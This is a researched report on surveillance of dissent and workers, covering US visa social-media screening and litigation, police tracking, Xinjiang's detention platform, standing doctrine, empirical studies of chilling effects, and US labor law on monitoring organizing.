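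Individuals have had mixed results. Immigration judges ended the deportation cases against Öztürk and Mohsen Mahdawi, a Columbia University student, after concluding that DHS had not proved they were removable. But in January 2026 a federal appeals court dismissed a petition by Mahmoud Khalil, another Columbia protester, as premature because he had to pursue his case through the immigration courts first. Khalil, a lawful permanent resident, plainly had an injury, since agents had arrested him in the lobby of his apartment building. Even someone the government has already penalized may therefore wait a long time before a federal judge considers whether the penalty was retaliation.

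### Police reading posts about data centers

Police can also treat criticism as a sign of danger without penalizing anyone. *Philly Cops Admit That They’re Tracking “First Amendment Activity” Critical of AI* (Sledge and Biddle, 2026) describes a confidential bulletin from December 2025 about opponents of AI data centers. The bulletin came from the Delaware Valley Intelligence Center, a fusion center (an office where local, state and federal agencies share information) housed in the Philadelphia Police Department. The center sent the warning to similar offices around the country.

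The center's staff had gathered news reports and social media posts, including an unnamed person's comment about wanting to "burn down" data centers, a Facebook meme, and references to a fictional revolt against thinking machines in the novel *Dune*. The bulletin warned that violent extremists were probably interested in attacking data centers, and it listed "disruptive First Amendment activity" as an indicator of risk. But it also said the center had no specific information about plans to attack such sites near Philadelphia.

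Police can legitimately look for threats of arson, and the First Amendment does not protect genuine threats, though it does protect political exaggeration. A joke about *Dune* is not a plan to commit arson. The bulletin's main weakness is that it treats lawful protest as a warning sign. As a result, a neighborhood group that blocked a road over its electricity bills might attract more police attention than a quiet person buying fuel.

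Sledge and Biddle describe nothing that requires AI, since an officer could have found every example with an ordinary search. The bulletin itself penalizes no one, but it could lead to harm if an officer who has read it treats people at a planning meeting as suspects. Federal rules bar many shared police intelligence databases from keeping information about a person's political views unless it relates directly to crime and there is reasonable suspicion against that person. It is less clear how those rules apply to a bulletin that does not name its subjects. Because this case comes from a leaked document and not a lawsuit, no judge has had to decide whether the center's reasons were adequate.

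### People who watch immigration agents

In September 2026 Common Cause, a group that campaigns for accountable government, filed a lawsuit challenging the treatment of people who follow and film immigration agents. The lawsuit's central claim is that federal agencies are illegally surveilling and intimidating peaceful observers (Joffe-Block, 2026, *Lawsuit challenges intimidation of DHS observers across the country*). The complaint was new then, and no court had tested its allegations.

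In January 2026 an agent in Maine was filmed telling an observer that the government had a "nice little database" and now considered the observer a domestic terrorist. DHS denied running a database of domestic terrorists but said it monitored and investigated threats, assaults and obstruction. The video is good evidence of what the agent said, but it does not show whether the database existed or whether the agent wanted to frighten the observer.

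In Minnesota the same month, an observer said in a court declaration that an agent had addressed her by name and told her he had facial recognition. Three days later she learned that the government had revoked her membership in Global Entry, a program that speeds trusted travelers through border checks. ICE has a phone app that compares a photographed face with government records, so it is plausible that software identified her. If an agency revoked her membership because of lawful filming, that would be an adverse action even though she kept her job and her liberty. But the timing alone does not prove why it was revoked, and she could not see the agency's files.

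The government generally maintains, correctly, that agents may investigate people who obstruct or threaten them, and an observer who blocks an agent's car can expect to be identified. Federal appeals courts in much of the country have also recognized a right to film police officers in public. The dispute is therefore mostly about when filming becomes obstruction, and about what the government does with the faces and names of people who stayed within the law.

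### Searches of license-plate networks

Roadside cameras can identify protesters who never post anything online. Automated license-plate readers photograph passing cars and record each plate with the time and place. Flock Safety, one of the main US suppliers, lets police forces search one another's cameras. To find out who attended a rally, an officer could list the cars seen nearby that afternoon, then look up their owners and other journeys. The list would also include people who had parked there for other reasons, such as a nurse working a shift at the hospital.

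In November 2025 EFF published an analysis of about 12 million searches that more than 3,900 agencies ran on a police network over ten months. It found that more than 50 agencies had run hundreds of searches connected with protests. Officers have to enter a reason for each search, and some had typed little more than the word "protest". Some searches seem to have concerned suspected crimes such as vandalism, but a short entry often does not show whether the officer was looking for a vandal or for everyone who had marched. The records do not identify anyone who lost a job, a permit or a visa because of the searches.

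Bondank (2026) argues in *The Law Can't Keep Up with Flock's AI Surveillance* that Flock's network of license plate cameras can track dissenters and that the law has not caught up. The Supreme Court held in 2018 that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of a person's past phone locations. It has not decided whether the same reasoning applies to a network of plate cameras, which records a car only at certain points but can do so for months.

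### A fused system in Xinjiang

The authorities in China's Xinjiang region built a system, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, that linked combined data from different sources directly to detention. Police used it in a campaign against Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim peoples that began in the mid-2010s. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a phone app that officers used with the platform and described it in *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019).

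The platform combined records from checkpoints, cameras, phones and home visits. Officers used the app to enter personal details such as blood type and religious practice. The platform alerted officers to anything it treated as irregular, such as unusually high electricity use, a phone that had gone silent or a car driven by someone other than its owner. Other grounds for suspicion included avoiding one's neighbors and often leaving home by the back door. Alerts came with instructions to investigate. An officer might question the person, check their phone for banned software and add the answers to their file.

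According to a leaked government bulletin, the platform produced 24,412 names of suspicious people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them, or 64%, to what the government called education and training, and placed 706 in criminal detention. In a later leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture, the reasons for detention included studying the Quran and repeatedly switching off a phone. The Chinese government called the first leak a fabrication and described the camps as vocational centers that prevented terrorism. However, independent experts judged the documents authentic, and former detainees gave similar accounts.

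The app shows what officers entered and received, but not all of how the central system chose names. That system may have relied mostly on simple rules. A rule that flags everyone who switches off a phone, for example, would be enough if officials were willing to detain people on that basis.

China announced in December 2019 that everyone in the centers had "graduated". In 2022 the UN human rights office concluded that the detentions in Xinjiang might amount to crimes against humanity. Researchers have found that courts gave many people long prison sentences. The most detailed evidence about the platform dates from 2016 to 2019, and outsiders know much less about how the police use it today.

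### Why fear of surveillance is seldom enough to sue

A person in the United States who suspects that the government keeps a file on their politics must first establish standing, the right to bring a case in federal court. They must show an actual or imminent injury that the defendant caused and a court could remedy. This rule keeps judges from deciding abstract disputes about government policy, but it is hard to satisfy when the policy is secret.

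In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), political activists challenged the US Army's collection of information about civilian protests, arguing that the program's existence discouraged people from speaking. The Supreme Court dismissed the case by five votes to four. It held that a "subjective chill" was not enough to sue without a specific present harm or a threat of specific future harm. The activists could point only to their fear, because the Army had not fired them from a job or denied them a license.

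*Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013) made the problem harder. Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a law that lets the government intercept the messages of foreigners abroad. They often spoke with people the government might want to watch, and some had begun flying overseas to talk in person. Again by five to four, the Court found no standing, because the harm depended on five uncertain steps:

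1. The government would target the foreigners they spoke with.
2. It would do so under this law and not some other power.
3. The special surveillance court would approve.
4. The government would succeed in intercepting messages.
5. Those messages would include the plaintiffs' own.

If each of the five steps were 80% likely and independent of the others, all five would happen only about a third of the time, though the Court itself assigned no probabilities. The Court required an injury that was "certainly impending", although it acknowledged that a substantial risk had sometimes been enough. It also refused to count the cost of the flights as an injury, because people cannot create standing by spending money to avoid a harm that may never happen.

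Eddington (2026), in *The Surveillance State's First Amendment Problem is No Longer Theoretical*, calls the result a closed loop. People cannot sue unless they prove that the government watched them, and the government keeps the proof secret. Eddington, who works at the libertarian Cato Institute, notes that the FBI searched data gathered under the law at issue in *Clapper* for Americans' communications as many as 3.4 million times in 2021. The people it searched for included racial justice protesters, journalists and donors to a congressional campaign. Eddington also argues that behavioral research has made chilling effects much less speculative than they seemed in 1972.

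Eddington's description fits secret programs well, but people can sometimes escape the loop he describes. Prosecutors may have to tell a defendant that evidence came from such surveillance, and the defendant can then challenge it. In one such case, a federal court ruled in January 2025 that searching this data for Americans' messages ordinarily requires a warrant, and the ruling was appealed. Leaks can also identify people who were watched, and the government can announce a program itself, as it has done with visa holders. None of these helps someone who was never prosecuted and whose file stays secret, such as a traveler who is repeatedly searched at the airport and never learns why.

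### Membership lists and the right to associate privately

*NAACP v. Alabama* (1958) is a better precedent for critics. Alabama demanded that the NAACP, a civil rights organization, name all its members in the state, and a state court fined it $100,000 for refusing. The NAACP showed that some members had lost their jobs or faced threats of violence after their names became known in the past. The Supreme Court unanimously held that the state could not force the NAACP to hand over the list. The Court also let the organization assert its members' rights, because they could not have sued in their own names without revealing their membership.

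The case differs from *Laird* because Alabama was ordering the NAACP to do something, while the Army had only watched. The NAACP also had evidence of past reprisals, so its members' fear had a clear basis. Private citizens had carried out those reprisals, but this did not matter because the state's demand would have made further reprisals possible.

The precedent is harder to apply when an agency uses software to infer who belongs to a group from public posts, shared contacts or cars parked outside a meeting. Because the agency never demands a membership list, the group has no order to resist and may never learn that a list exists. But the visa program does make demands. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of their suit, the unions object to the requirement that people already lawfully in the country make their profiles public when they reapply for a visa. A public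 profile can reveal a person's friends and groups as well as their opinions, which makes this claim more like *NAACP* than *Laird*.

### What the October 2026 ruling means

The government asked the court in New York to dismiss the unions' case for lack of standing, according to Law360's *International Union, United Automobile, Aerospace and Agricultural Implement Workers of America*. The unions replied that First Amendment injuries to their members were enough to give them standing, and in May 2026 they cited a recent Supreme Court decision in support, Law360 also reports. EFF (2026) announced that on October 1 Judge Alvin Hellerstein refused to dismiss the suit.

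To let the case continue, Hellerstein had to accept that the unions had plausibly alleged an injury. The unions made that argument in several steps, each meant to avoid the problem in *Laird*.

A union can sue for its members if at least one of them could have sued alone, if the case relates to the union's purpose, and if the members do not each need to take part. This matters because a graduate student on a visa might not dare to sue Rubio in their own name. Khalil, whom the government had already arrested, had been a member of the United Auto Workers, so the union could point to his arrest.

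Next, the unions had to describe what happened to members. They say noncitizens deleted accounts, stopped posting and avoided protests because they feared arrest or losing a visa. *Our Lawsuit Against the Trump Administration's Social Media Surveillance Moves Forward* (Femia, 2026), written by one of the unions' lawyers, describes this as a choice between speaking freely and protecting one's immigration status. *Labor Unions, EFF Sue Trump Administration to Stop Ideological Surveillance* (beSpacific) reports a union survey in which more than 80% of noncitizen respondents from the United Auto Workers who knew of the program said they had changed their online activity. For the communications workers' union, the figure was more than 40%. People who had changed their behavior may have been more likely to answer, so these figures are better evidence that such members exist than of how common they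 are.

By themselves, those reactions might be the kind of subjective chill that failed in *Laird*. The third step links them to a credible threat. The Supreme Court has let people challenge a law before anyone enforces it against them if they want to say something that the Constitution arguably protects and the law arguably forbids, and enforcement is a real prospect. The unions make a similar argument about the visa program. Officials publicly said which opinions they would revoke visas for, and then did so. In October 2025, for example, the State Department posted examples of comments about the murder of the activist Charlie Kirk that had led it to revoke six people's visas. A union member who wants to post something similar has to assume far less than the plaintiffs in *Clapper* did.

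The unions also allege that they were harmed themselves, because members gave up leadership posts, hesitated to attend events and stayed out of union elections, and some prospective members decided not to join. This claim is strong if the unions can prove it, because a union depends on people taking part. Their complaint that they had to redirect resources is weaker, because the Supreme Court said in 2024 that an organization can't create standing just by spending money to oppose a policy.

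Finally, the unions had to connect these injuries to the government and show that a court could help. The connection is easier to show when named officials have made threats than when a program is secret. An order to stop penalizing lawful opinions could reasonably lead some members to speak again, though others might not trust it.

One adequate injury is enough for a claim to proceed, so the ruling does not mean that every item on this list is valid. At this stage, a judge assumes that the factual allegations are true and decides whether they would support a case. The unions still have to prove that members withdrew because of the program and not for another reason, such as graduating. Hellerstein has not found that any AI tool read a particular member's posts or that the program violates the Constitution, and allowing the suit to proceed does not stop the surveillance.

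### Whether noncitizens can lose a visa for lawful speech

Even if the unions prove their injuries, they still have to win on the law. Legal Reader quotes State Department spokesman Tommy Pigott: "aliens do not have the same First Amendment rights as American citizens". The government also argues that it has no duty to let people come to the country to commit anti-American or antisemitic acts.

The Supreme Court's decisions support both sides. In 1945 it stopped the deportation of Harry Bridges, an Australian-born union leader accused of ties to the Communist Party, and said that foreigners living in the United States have freedom of speech. In 1952 it upheld the deportation of former party members. In 1972 it let the government refuse a visa to a Belgian Marxist who wanted to lecture, provided officials had a legitimate reason that was valid on its face. The government's power is therefore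 strongest over people still abroad. The unions' members already live in the United States, which helps them, but many will need a new visa if they travel.

Lower courts have also divided over similar programs. In 2023 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, in *Doc Society v. Pompeo*, dismissed two documentary film organizations' challenge to an earlier rule requiring visa applicants to disclose their social media accounts, relying on the broad discretion that Congress and the president have over immigration. In July 2026, however, a judge on the same court temporarily blocked a different State Department policy that the department had presented as fighting censorship. Law360's *DC Judge Stays State Dept. 'Censorship' Policy* reports that the judge thought a coalition of researchers would probably show that the policy unlawfully targeted people for protected viewpoints and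 for their work on content moderation.

These cases concern different policies. An official might ask for an account name to confirm an applicant's identity or find a real threat, but one who revokes a visa because of a newspaper article is acting on the opinion it expresses. The unions have a stronger case if they can show that the government collects account names to find opinions. Their best evidence is probably the government's own cables about "hostile attitudes" toward US culture and institutions.

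## How strong is the evidence that surveillance silences people?

The evidence is fairly strong that some people avoid sensitive subjects when reminded that they may be under surveillance. It is weaker on how many people do this, how long it lasts and whether it changes the outcome of a protest or a union campaign, partly because researchers are trying to measure things that didn't happen, such as an article nobody read or a complaint nobody made. They have compared behavior before and after a surveillance scandal, run experiments that remind only some participants of surveillance, and asked people what they gave up.

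### Wikipedia after the Snowden disclosures

In June 2013 newspapers began to publish secret documents from Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA). The documents described PRISM, a program for collecting data from Google, Facebook and other internet companies. The program had been running for years, so the disclosures changed what the public knew without changing how much the agency collected. They gave researchers a date on which millions of people learned that the government might be watching them.

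*Chilling Effects: Online Surveillance and Wikipedia Use* (Penney, 2016) counted visits to 48 English Wikipedia articles on subjects such as dirty bombs, suicide attacks and eco-terrorism, chosen from a list of terrorism keywords that the Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. The data cover 81 million page views from January 2012 to August 2014. Average monthly views fell by about 19%, from 2.78 million to 2.25 million, after the June 2013 disclosures about NSA surveillance.

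An average can fall because readers were already losing interest, so Penney also used a method called interrupted time series analysis. It fits one straight line to the months before an event and another to the months after it:

monthly views = starting level + (trend × months since start) + immediate change + (change in trend × months since event)

The last two terms apply only after the event. The immediate change was a drop of 995,085 views, about a third of the total for May 2013.

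However, fighting between Israel and Hamas distorted this result by sending huge numbers of readers to the article on Hamas in November 2012 and July 2014. When Penney removed that article, the immediate drop shrank to 693,617 views, or about 24%. Views of the remaining articles rose by about 41,000 a month before the disclosures and fell by about 26,000 a month afterwards. With the Hamas article included, the change in trend was not statistically significant. Removing it is reasonable, since the fighting had little to do with the NSA, but the evidence for a lasting effect then depends on whether one article out of 48 is included.

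Traffic to all of English Wikipedia also fell in June 2013, by about 15%, so Penney compared the terrorism articles with others that seemed unlikely to worry anyone.

| Articles | Estimated drop in June 2013 | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| 47 terrorism articles (without Hamas) | 24% | Yes |
| 30 terrorism articles rated most sensitive | 26% | Yes |
| Domestic security agencies and related subjects | 19% | No |
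| Infrastructure, such as bridges and power grids | 2% | No |
| All of English Wikipedia | 15% | Yes |

The drop for domestic security articles initially looked uncomfortably close to the drop for terrorism articles. It shrank to 7% when Penney corrected for the tendency of each month's traffic to resemble the previous month's, while the drop for the sensitive terrorism articles barely changed, at 25%. After allowing for the general fall in traffic, Penney attributes a drop of roughly 10% to the disclosures, which is a better estimate of the chilling effect than the 30% from the first analysis.

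The study has other weaknesses. It covers millions of readers but fits two trend lines to only 32 monthly totals. It counts page views, not people, so it can't show who stopped reading or whether they found the information elsewhere. The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017), a review in Wikipedia's community newspaper, praised the careful method but noted that the study counted only desktop views while readers were moving to phones. That gradual shift can't easily explain a sudden drop in one month, and it should have affected the articles on bridges too, but it might explain some of the slower decline afterwards.

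Changing news interest is harder to rule out. An article reposted by Strategic Study India (2016) suggests that months of stories about the NSA may have distracted people from terrorism. The comparison articles don't settle this, because the public can lose interest in terrorism without losing interest in power grids. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may also have made readers unusually curious about terrorism just before the disclosures, which would make the later drop look larger.

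Penney also asked 415 online workers to rate the 48 subjects. On a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely), they rated their chance of avoiding a subject under government monitoring at 2.62 on average. They rated their chance of getting into trouble lower, which fits the idea that monitoring itself puts people off. But 2.62 is below the middle of the scale, so the average rater didn't expect to avoid these subjects. A drop of around 10% is consistent with that, since only a minority of readers would have to stay away.

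### Google searches in eleven countries

Google searches also changed after the disclosures. In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, Marthews and Tucker (2015) collected weekly figures for 282 search terms in the United States and its ten largest trading partners during 2013. Some terms came from the government list that Penney used, others were personally embarrassing, and a third group were Google's most popular searches of the year. Nearly 6,000 online workers each rated how likely one term was to get someone into trouble with the government or a friend.

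Searches for the terms most likely to get someone in trouble with the government fell by roughly 10%. These were the main terms affected in the United States, but in the other countries searches for personally sensitive terms also fell, which suggests that some people worried about more than being mistaken for a terrorist. A later version of the study extended the data to 41 countries and still found a significant fall.

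Marthews and Tucker accounted for the news more fully than Penney did. They controlled for the number of news stories and checked for a similar fall at other dates. This makes distraction a less convincing explanation, although a count of stories only roughly measures what people were curious about.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. An earlier version of the study, which Penney cites, put the fall at 5%. Google publishes an index from 0 to 100 based on each term's share of all searches, not the number of searches, so a term can fall on the index because people searched more for other things. The popular terms provide a comparison, but nobody outside Google can convert the result into a number of people. StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014) called early reports suggesting that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words "a wild exaggeration" of an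 interesting finding.

Some users may have moved their searches to another search engine instead of giving them up. A 2020 study by Rosso and colleagues found that traffic to DuckDuckGo, a search engine that promises more privacy, rose sharply from June 2013. According to Marthews and Tucker, DuckDuckGo still had only 0.4% of Google's traffic at the end of that year. But sensitive searches are a small part of all searches, and those may be the ones that people moved. Surveillance would then have changed these people's behavior, but they would not have lost access to information.

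### Experiments with reminders of surveillance

In a 2016 experiment, the communication researcher Elizabeth Stoycheff showed 255 people a fictional Facebook post about US airstrikes against the Islamic State group. Some of them, chosen at random, first read a reminder that the NSA monitors what citizens do online. The reminder made people less willing to give their opinion if they thought most others disagreed with them, especially if they considered the surveillance justified. Changes in the news can't explain this difference, because both groups took part in the same period. However, the sample was small, and the experiment measured what people said they would do about an invented post.

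Stoycheff's 2023 experiment with 540 Americans compared a website notice about surveillance with one about the removal of content. Both notices produced negative feelings, but only the surveillance notice led to self-censorship, according to the literature review in *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication* (Festic, Büchi and colleagues, 2026). This helps separate the fear of being watched from general annoyance with a website.

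Festic and colleagues ran their own longer experiment with 827 internet users in German-speaking Switzerland over six weeks in 2023. The sample matched the online population by age, gender and education. Every three days, participants received a notification and a short news article on a sensitive topic, such as online dating or health apps. Each time, they had a 70% chance of getting a version that mentioned the collection of personal data. For example, one article described a new abortion ban in US states, while the version that mentioned data collection described women deleting period-tracking apps because someone might use their data to enforce the ban. The researchers told participants the study was about online news.

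Participants then answered questions about the topic. The researchers compared each person's answers after the surveillance versions with the same person's answers after the ordinary ones, so lasting differences between cautious and outspoken people could not produce the result. All three outcomes fell:

- Comfort with sharing an opinion fell by 0.17 points on a five-point scale.
- The odds of being comfortable searching for information on the topic fell by 13%. Someone who would otherwise have had a 50% chance of being comfortable would now have about a 47% chance.
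- The odds of disclosing personal information fell by 23%, which would reduce a 50% chance to about 44%.

Festic and colleagues acknowledge that these effects are small. They think the real effects are larger, because participants trusted the university and were already used to constant data collection. In follow-up discussions with 33 participants, some said they were more cautious in everyday life than in the experiment. Larger effects are plausible, but this evidence again relies on people's own accounts, and the researchers had just shown participants their individual results.

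It is also unclear how much of the effect came from a sense of being watched. The surveillance versions raised participants' agreement with statements such as "My every move is watched online" by only 0.04 points on a five-point scale, while comfort with sharing opinions fell four times as much. The articles' frightening content may explain part of the effect. For example, a woman who reads that her app data could help enforce an abortion ban learns about a possible punishment as well as surveillance.

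The study also compared participants with one another. Those who happened to see more surveillance articles were significantly less comfortable searching, but not significantly less comfortable sharing opinions or disclosing information. These two null results are only weak evidence against an effect, because everyone had the same 70% chance each time and so most people saw a similar number of surveillance articles. For opinions, the estimated effect of seeing only surveillance articles rather than none was a fall of 0.42 points, with a margin of error of about 0.5. That is consistent with no effect, but also with one several times larger than 0.17.

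The trend over time is a better reason to doubt that the effects last. Comfort with sharing opinions rose by about 0.23 points between the first and last prompts, which is more than a single surveillance article reduced it. Participants may have grown used to the warnings, or just to the study. However, their willingness to disclose personal information fell over the same period.

### Surveys of self-censorship

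Surveys produce much higher numbers than experiments. Marthews and Tucker report that 28% of members who responded to a late 2013 survey by the US writers' organization PEN had censored themselves because of the Snowden disclosures. In PEN's own breakdown, the 28% had cut back on or avoided social media, while 16% had avoided writing or speaking about a particular topic. The 16% figure is closer to what people usually mean by silencing a writer. Members worried about surveillance may also have been more likely to respond.

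Surveys about private companies' use of data have similar results. In a 2020 survey of 1,202 Swiss internet users by Latzer and colleagues, between 20% and 45% reported holding back, depending on the activity. In 2018 the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica was found to have collected Facebook data on millions of people without their consent. A few months later, 42% of more than 2,200 American social media users surveyed said the scandal had changed their behavior on Facebook. *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era*, Penney's (2025) introduction to the book *Chilling Effects*, reports that a quarter of those surveyed said they had censored their posts and 10% had deleted or deactivated their accounts.

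These percentages can't be compared directly with the 10% falls in searches and page views. Someone who once decided against posting a joke can truthfully report self-censorship, even if they posted as usual the rest of the year. And respondents who dislike Facebook may say a scandal made them use it less when they were already cutting back.

People can also underreport the effects of surveillance. In a survey of Muslim Americans described in Pacific Standard's *The Chilling Effect Is Real*, 77.2% said they did not know any other Muslims who had changed their online habits to avoid government attention. The article suggests that some respondents may not have wanted to criticize security measures to a stranger on the telephone. If so, survey answers are least reliable from the people with most to fear from surveillance. But most respondents may simply not have seen anyone change their habits.

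### People whom governments have already targeted

Interviews give a much fuller picture of what surveillance does to people who organize others. The largest recent interview study is by Gina Romero, the United Nations Special Rapporteur on freedom of assembly and association, and the academics Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray. Computer Weekly's *Chilling effects of surveillance threaten democracy, UN finds* reports that they gathered testimony from 152 activists, human rights defenders and journalists in 84 countries and territories, who had all been targeted by some form of digital surveillance. Romero presented a report based on the study to the UN Human Rights Council in June 2026.

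Some interviewees had stopped going to protests or using social media, but many had made less obvious changes. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *UN Special Rapporteur Report* describes organizations that removed critical words from their publications or presented human rights work as neutral aid. *The Quiet Erosion of Collective Action Under Digital Surveillance* (Romero, 2026) adds that some deleted their websites and archives to protect staff. Others diverted money from their main work to digital security. Colleagues, donors and relatives sometimes kept their distance because they feared guilt by association.

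Counting deleted posts would miss most of this. An advocacy group that still publishes every month but no longer uses the word "torture" looks as active as before. The loss of trust matters particularly for organizing, which depends on people being willing to talk to someone they don't know well.

The study is much weaker evidence of how common these effects are. It includes fewer than two people per country on average, and the researchers chose them because they had been targets. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that they were compared with similar activists who had not been targeted. The selection may also exaggerate effects, because people with painful experiences had more reason to take part, or hide them, because people who gave up activism altogether would have been hard to find.

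Smaller studies examine particular countries in more depth. In *‘I started seeing shadows everywhere’*, Stevens, Fussey and Murray (2023) used interviews to examine surveillance in Zimbabwe, where people worry about informers as well as phones and social media. The same research group interviewed 44 people in Uganda and Zimbabwe about how fear of surveillance affected their political participation. Surveillance in such places often comes with arrests or violence, so it is hard to tell what effect monitoring would have on its own. This also makes the findings a poor guide to how office workers react to productivity trackers.

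Individual American cases have the same problem. In August 2020, dozens of New York police officers surrounded the apartment of Derrick Ingram, a Black Lives Matter activist, after the police used facial recognition in their investigation. According to Penney, Ingram later moderated his activism, withdrew from social events and turned down a job he had wanted. The effect on him is clear, but the officers at his door may have frightened him far more than the facial recognition did.

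Romero responds to doubts about causation by arguing that activists experience surveillance as a whole. The effects of a camera at a march, spyware on a phone and a stranger in a group chat add up, so looking for the effect of each tool misses the harm. Romero wants governments and companies to take precautions without waiting for proof that a particular tool caused a particular injury. This is a reasonable argument for caution, but it doesn't help an agency decide which tools to give up or show how much fear would remain if one were removed.

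### Why people might keep quiet

Researchers disagree about what makes people hold back. The usual legal explanation, which the American scholar Frederick Schauer set out in 1978, is fear of punishment. Laws are vague and courts make mistakes, so people avoid even lawful speech that might be close to what the law forbids. This explanation fits the visa holders in the unions' lawsuit well, because officials have named opinions that can make someone lose a visa.

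It fits Wikipedia less well. Penney found no sign that anyone had been prosecuted for reading an encyclopedia, and concludes that fear of prosecution can't fully explain the drop. Readers could still have wrongly feared prosecution, or worried about a lesser penalty such as extra questions at an airport, but page views don't record their reasons.

Penney's book proposes a broader explanation, that chilling effects are a strong form of conformity. When people feel threatened, they do what they think others would do or expect of them, because staying with the group feels safer. They may do so without noticing. The book identifies four factors that make the effect stronger: observation, uncertainty about the rules, personal threats, and the power of whoever is watching. It predicts that each additional factor strengthens the chilling effect.

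This theory explains why people might change what they say as well as say less. For example, it would explain why a charity adopts the government's vocabulary. But it also implies that surveillance could make speech more extreme, if extreme speech is the norm in someone's group. Because the theory can explain both responses, it is hard to test unless researchers find out what people believe the norm is before measuring how they respond.

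A third explanation is the spiral of silence, which can occur without surveillance. The German researcher Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann argued in 1974 that people keep quiet when they believe they are in the minority, because they fear isolation. Their silence makes the minority look smaller, which discourages others from speaking. In a 2014 Pew Research Center survey of 1,801 US adults, people were less willing to discuss the Snowden disclosures if they thought others disagreed with them. Respondents were also more willing to discuss the disclosures in person than on social media.

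Some evidence separates the fear of being in the minority from the fear of surveillance. In a 2024 survey of 484 Turkish users of X by Oz and Yanik, people who felt more watched were less willing to express opinions, while their beliefs about what the majority thought made no difference. The survey could not establish cause, since generally anxious people might both feel watched and say little. Stoycheff's 2016 experiment suggests that the two fears can also work together, because the reminder of surveillance mattered most to people who thought they were outnumbered.

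Each explanation suggests a different remedy. Suppose a nurse hesitates to post a complaint about staffing in a group chat that managers might read. If the nurse fears dismissal, a credible promise that nobody will be punished should help. If the nurse mainly fears being the only one to complain, learning that thirty colleagues feel the same way would help more. If being observed is enough to make the nurse conform, moving the conversation somewhere managers can't see would help more than either. The nurse might well have all three worries.

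### Null results and protest

Some studies have found little or no chilling. Stubenvoll and Binder (2024) taught 500 Austrian students, most of them women, about data collection and online privacy, and none of the lessons significantly changed their behavior. This suggests that information alone doesn't always frighten people, which is encouraging for anyone who wants companies to disclose their monitoring. But learning how websites collect data is quite different from learning that your own manager has a file on you.

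A German law that took effect in 2017 required social media companies to remove illegal content quickly. Maaß and colleagues examined more than 7 million comments on the Facebook pages of German parties and news outlets before and after the change. The proportion of deleted comments rose slightly for two months, but people did not comment less often or become more cautious. Because the law concerned removal and not monitoring, this result counts more against general claims about chilling effects than against claims about surveillance.

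Surveillance can also lead people to resist. Hong Kong's national security law of 2020 criminalized some political speech and association. Mak and colleagues surveyed 504 residents in two rounds and found no direct effect on their political expression on Facebook. Opponents of the government feared the law more, which led them to protect their privacy more carefully, and those who did took part in politics more. In the Swiss experiment, Festic and colleagues found a few people who became more comfortable speaking after reading about surveillance. The researchers suggest the cause is reactance, the urge to reassert a threatened freedom.

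These findings don't disprove the others. The people who answered both rounds in Hong Kong may have been braver than those who dropped out or refused, and Facebook is only one place to express an opinion. An average can also hide opposite reactions. If ten workers go quiet and five become more active, a researcher will find a modest overall decline in activity, though the campaign may have lost its hesitant supporters and gained some determined ones. Even if the campaign grows, those ten workers have still lost something.

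Penney replies to skeptics that newer research has moved past the question of whether chilling effects exist. That is fair, since traffic data and randomized experiments both show people holding back. Given this evidence, courts have sometimes been too dismissive in treating such effects as purely subjective. But Penney also writes that the threat of NSA surveillance chilled tens of millions of people or more. The Wikipedia study can't support that number, because it counted page views, and one person can account for many of them.

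### From search terms to union cards

The best-supported claim is that publicity about surveillance makes some people avoid sensitive topics for a time. Two sets of traffic data and several experiments support this, although their estimates of the size of the effect differ. It is also well established that many activists who know they are targets change how they work, though the proportion is unknown. The measurements do not support claims that the effect lasts for years or weakens democracy as a whole.

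Nearly all of this evidence concerns surveillance that people knew about or suspected. Marthews and Tucker note that they measured the effect of publicity about government monitoring, not of the monitoring itself. Their results therefore provide little evidence about the effect of scores that workers never hear of, like those at Whole Foods before the leak.

None of the studies described here measured support for a union or tested what happens when workers learn that software has scored them. Penney's theory predicts a strong effect at work, because employers have power over their staff and workers rarely know how a score is calculated. But workers also have colleagues who can reassure them and a grievance they may care about more than a reader cares about an encyclopedia article.

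Even a small effect could matter. US workers generally need signatures from 30% of a proposed bargaining unit to get a union election. Suppose a warehouse has 200 workers, so 60 must sign, and 66 would sign if they felt unobserved. If news of a risk score discourages 10% of those 66, about 59 sign, which is too few for an election. If the same news also angers five workers who hadn't planned to sign, and they sign, the total is 64 and the campaign goes ahead.

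The 10% in this example comes from searches for terrorism-related terms, and there is no good reason to expect the same figure for union cards. The effect on the vote is even less certain, because US union elections normally use a secret ballot. A worker who is afraid to speak in the break room can still vote for the union, although they may have heard fewer arguments for it by then. The claim that an AI score can swing a union vote is therefore still a plausible guess. Researchers could learn more by tracking complaints and card signing at sites where the same company introduced monitoring at different times.

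## When does US labor law forbid monitoring or scoring workers?

Under the National Labor Relations Act, an employer may not take unusual steps to watch workers organize, make them believe it is watching, or penalize them for organizing. It may generally monitor its whole workforce for ordinary business reasons, even if this makes organizing harder. Most productivity software is lawful under this rule. A worker penalized by the software usually has to prove that somebody at the company knew about the organizing and held it against them.

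Workers bring these claims by filing a charge with a regional office of the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), normally within six months. They can't take the claims to court themselves. Lawyers who answer to the Board's General Counsel investigate and decide whether to prosecute. An agency judge hears the case, and the Board, whose members the president appoints, rules on appeals. The General Counsel therefore strongly influences which legal arguments the Board considers.

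### Watching workers organize

Section 8(a)(1) of the Act forbids employers to interfere with, restrain or coerce workers who use their Section 7 rights. The Board looks at whether an employer's conduct would tend to do this, so a worker doesn't have to show that anyone was coerced or held back.

Whether surveillance is legal depends mainly on whether the employer did something out of the ordinary to observe protected activity. A supervisor who overhears union talk while crossing the canteen has not broken the law. According to Frerick and colleagues, the Board has found violations where managers watched workers through binoculars, posted guards where there had been none, or began sitting with workers during breaks in the middle of a campaign.

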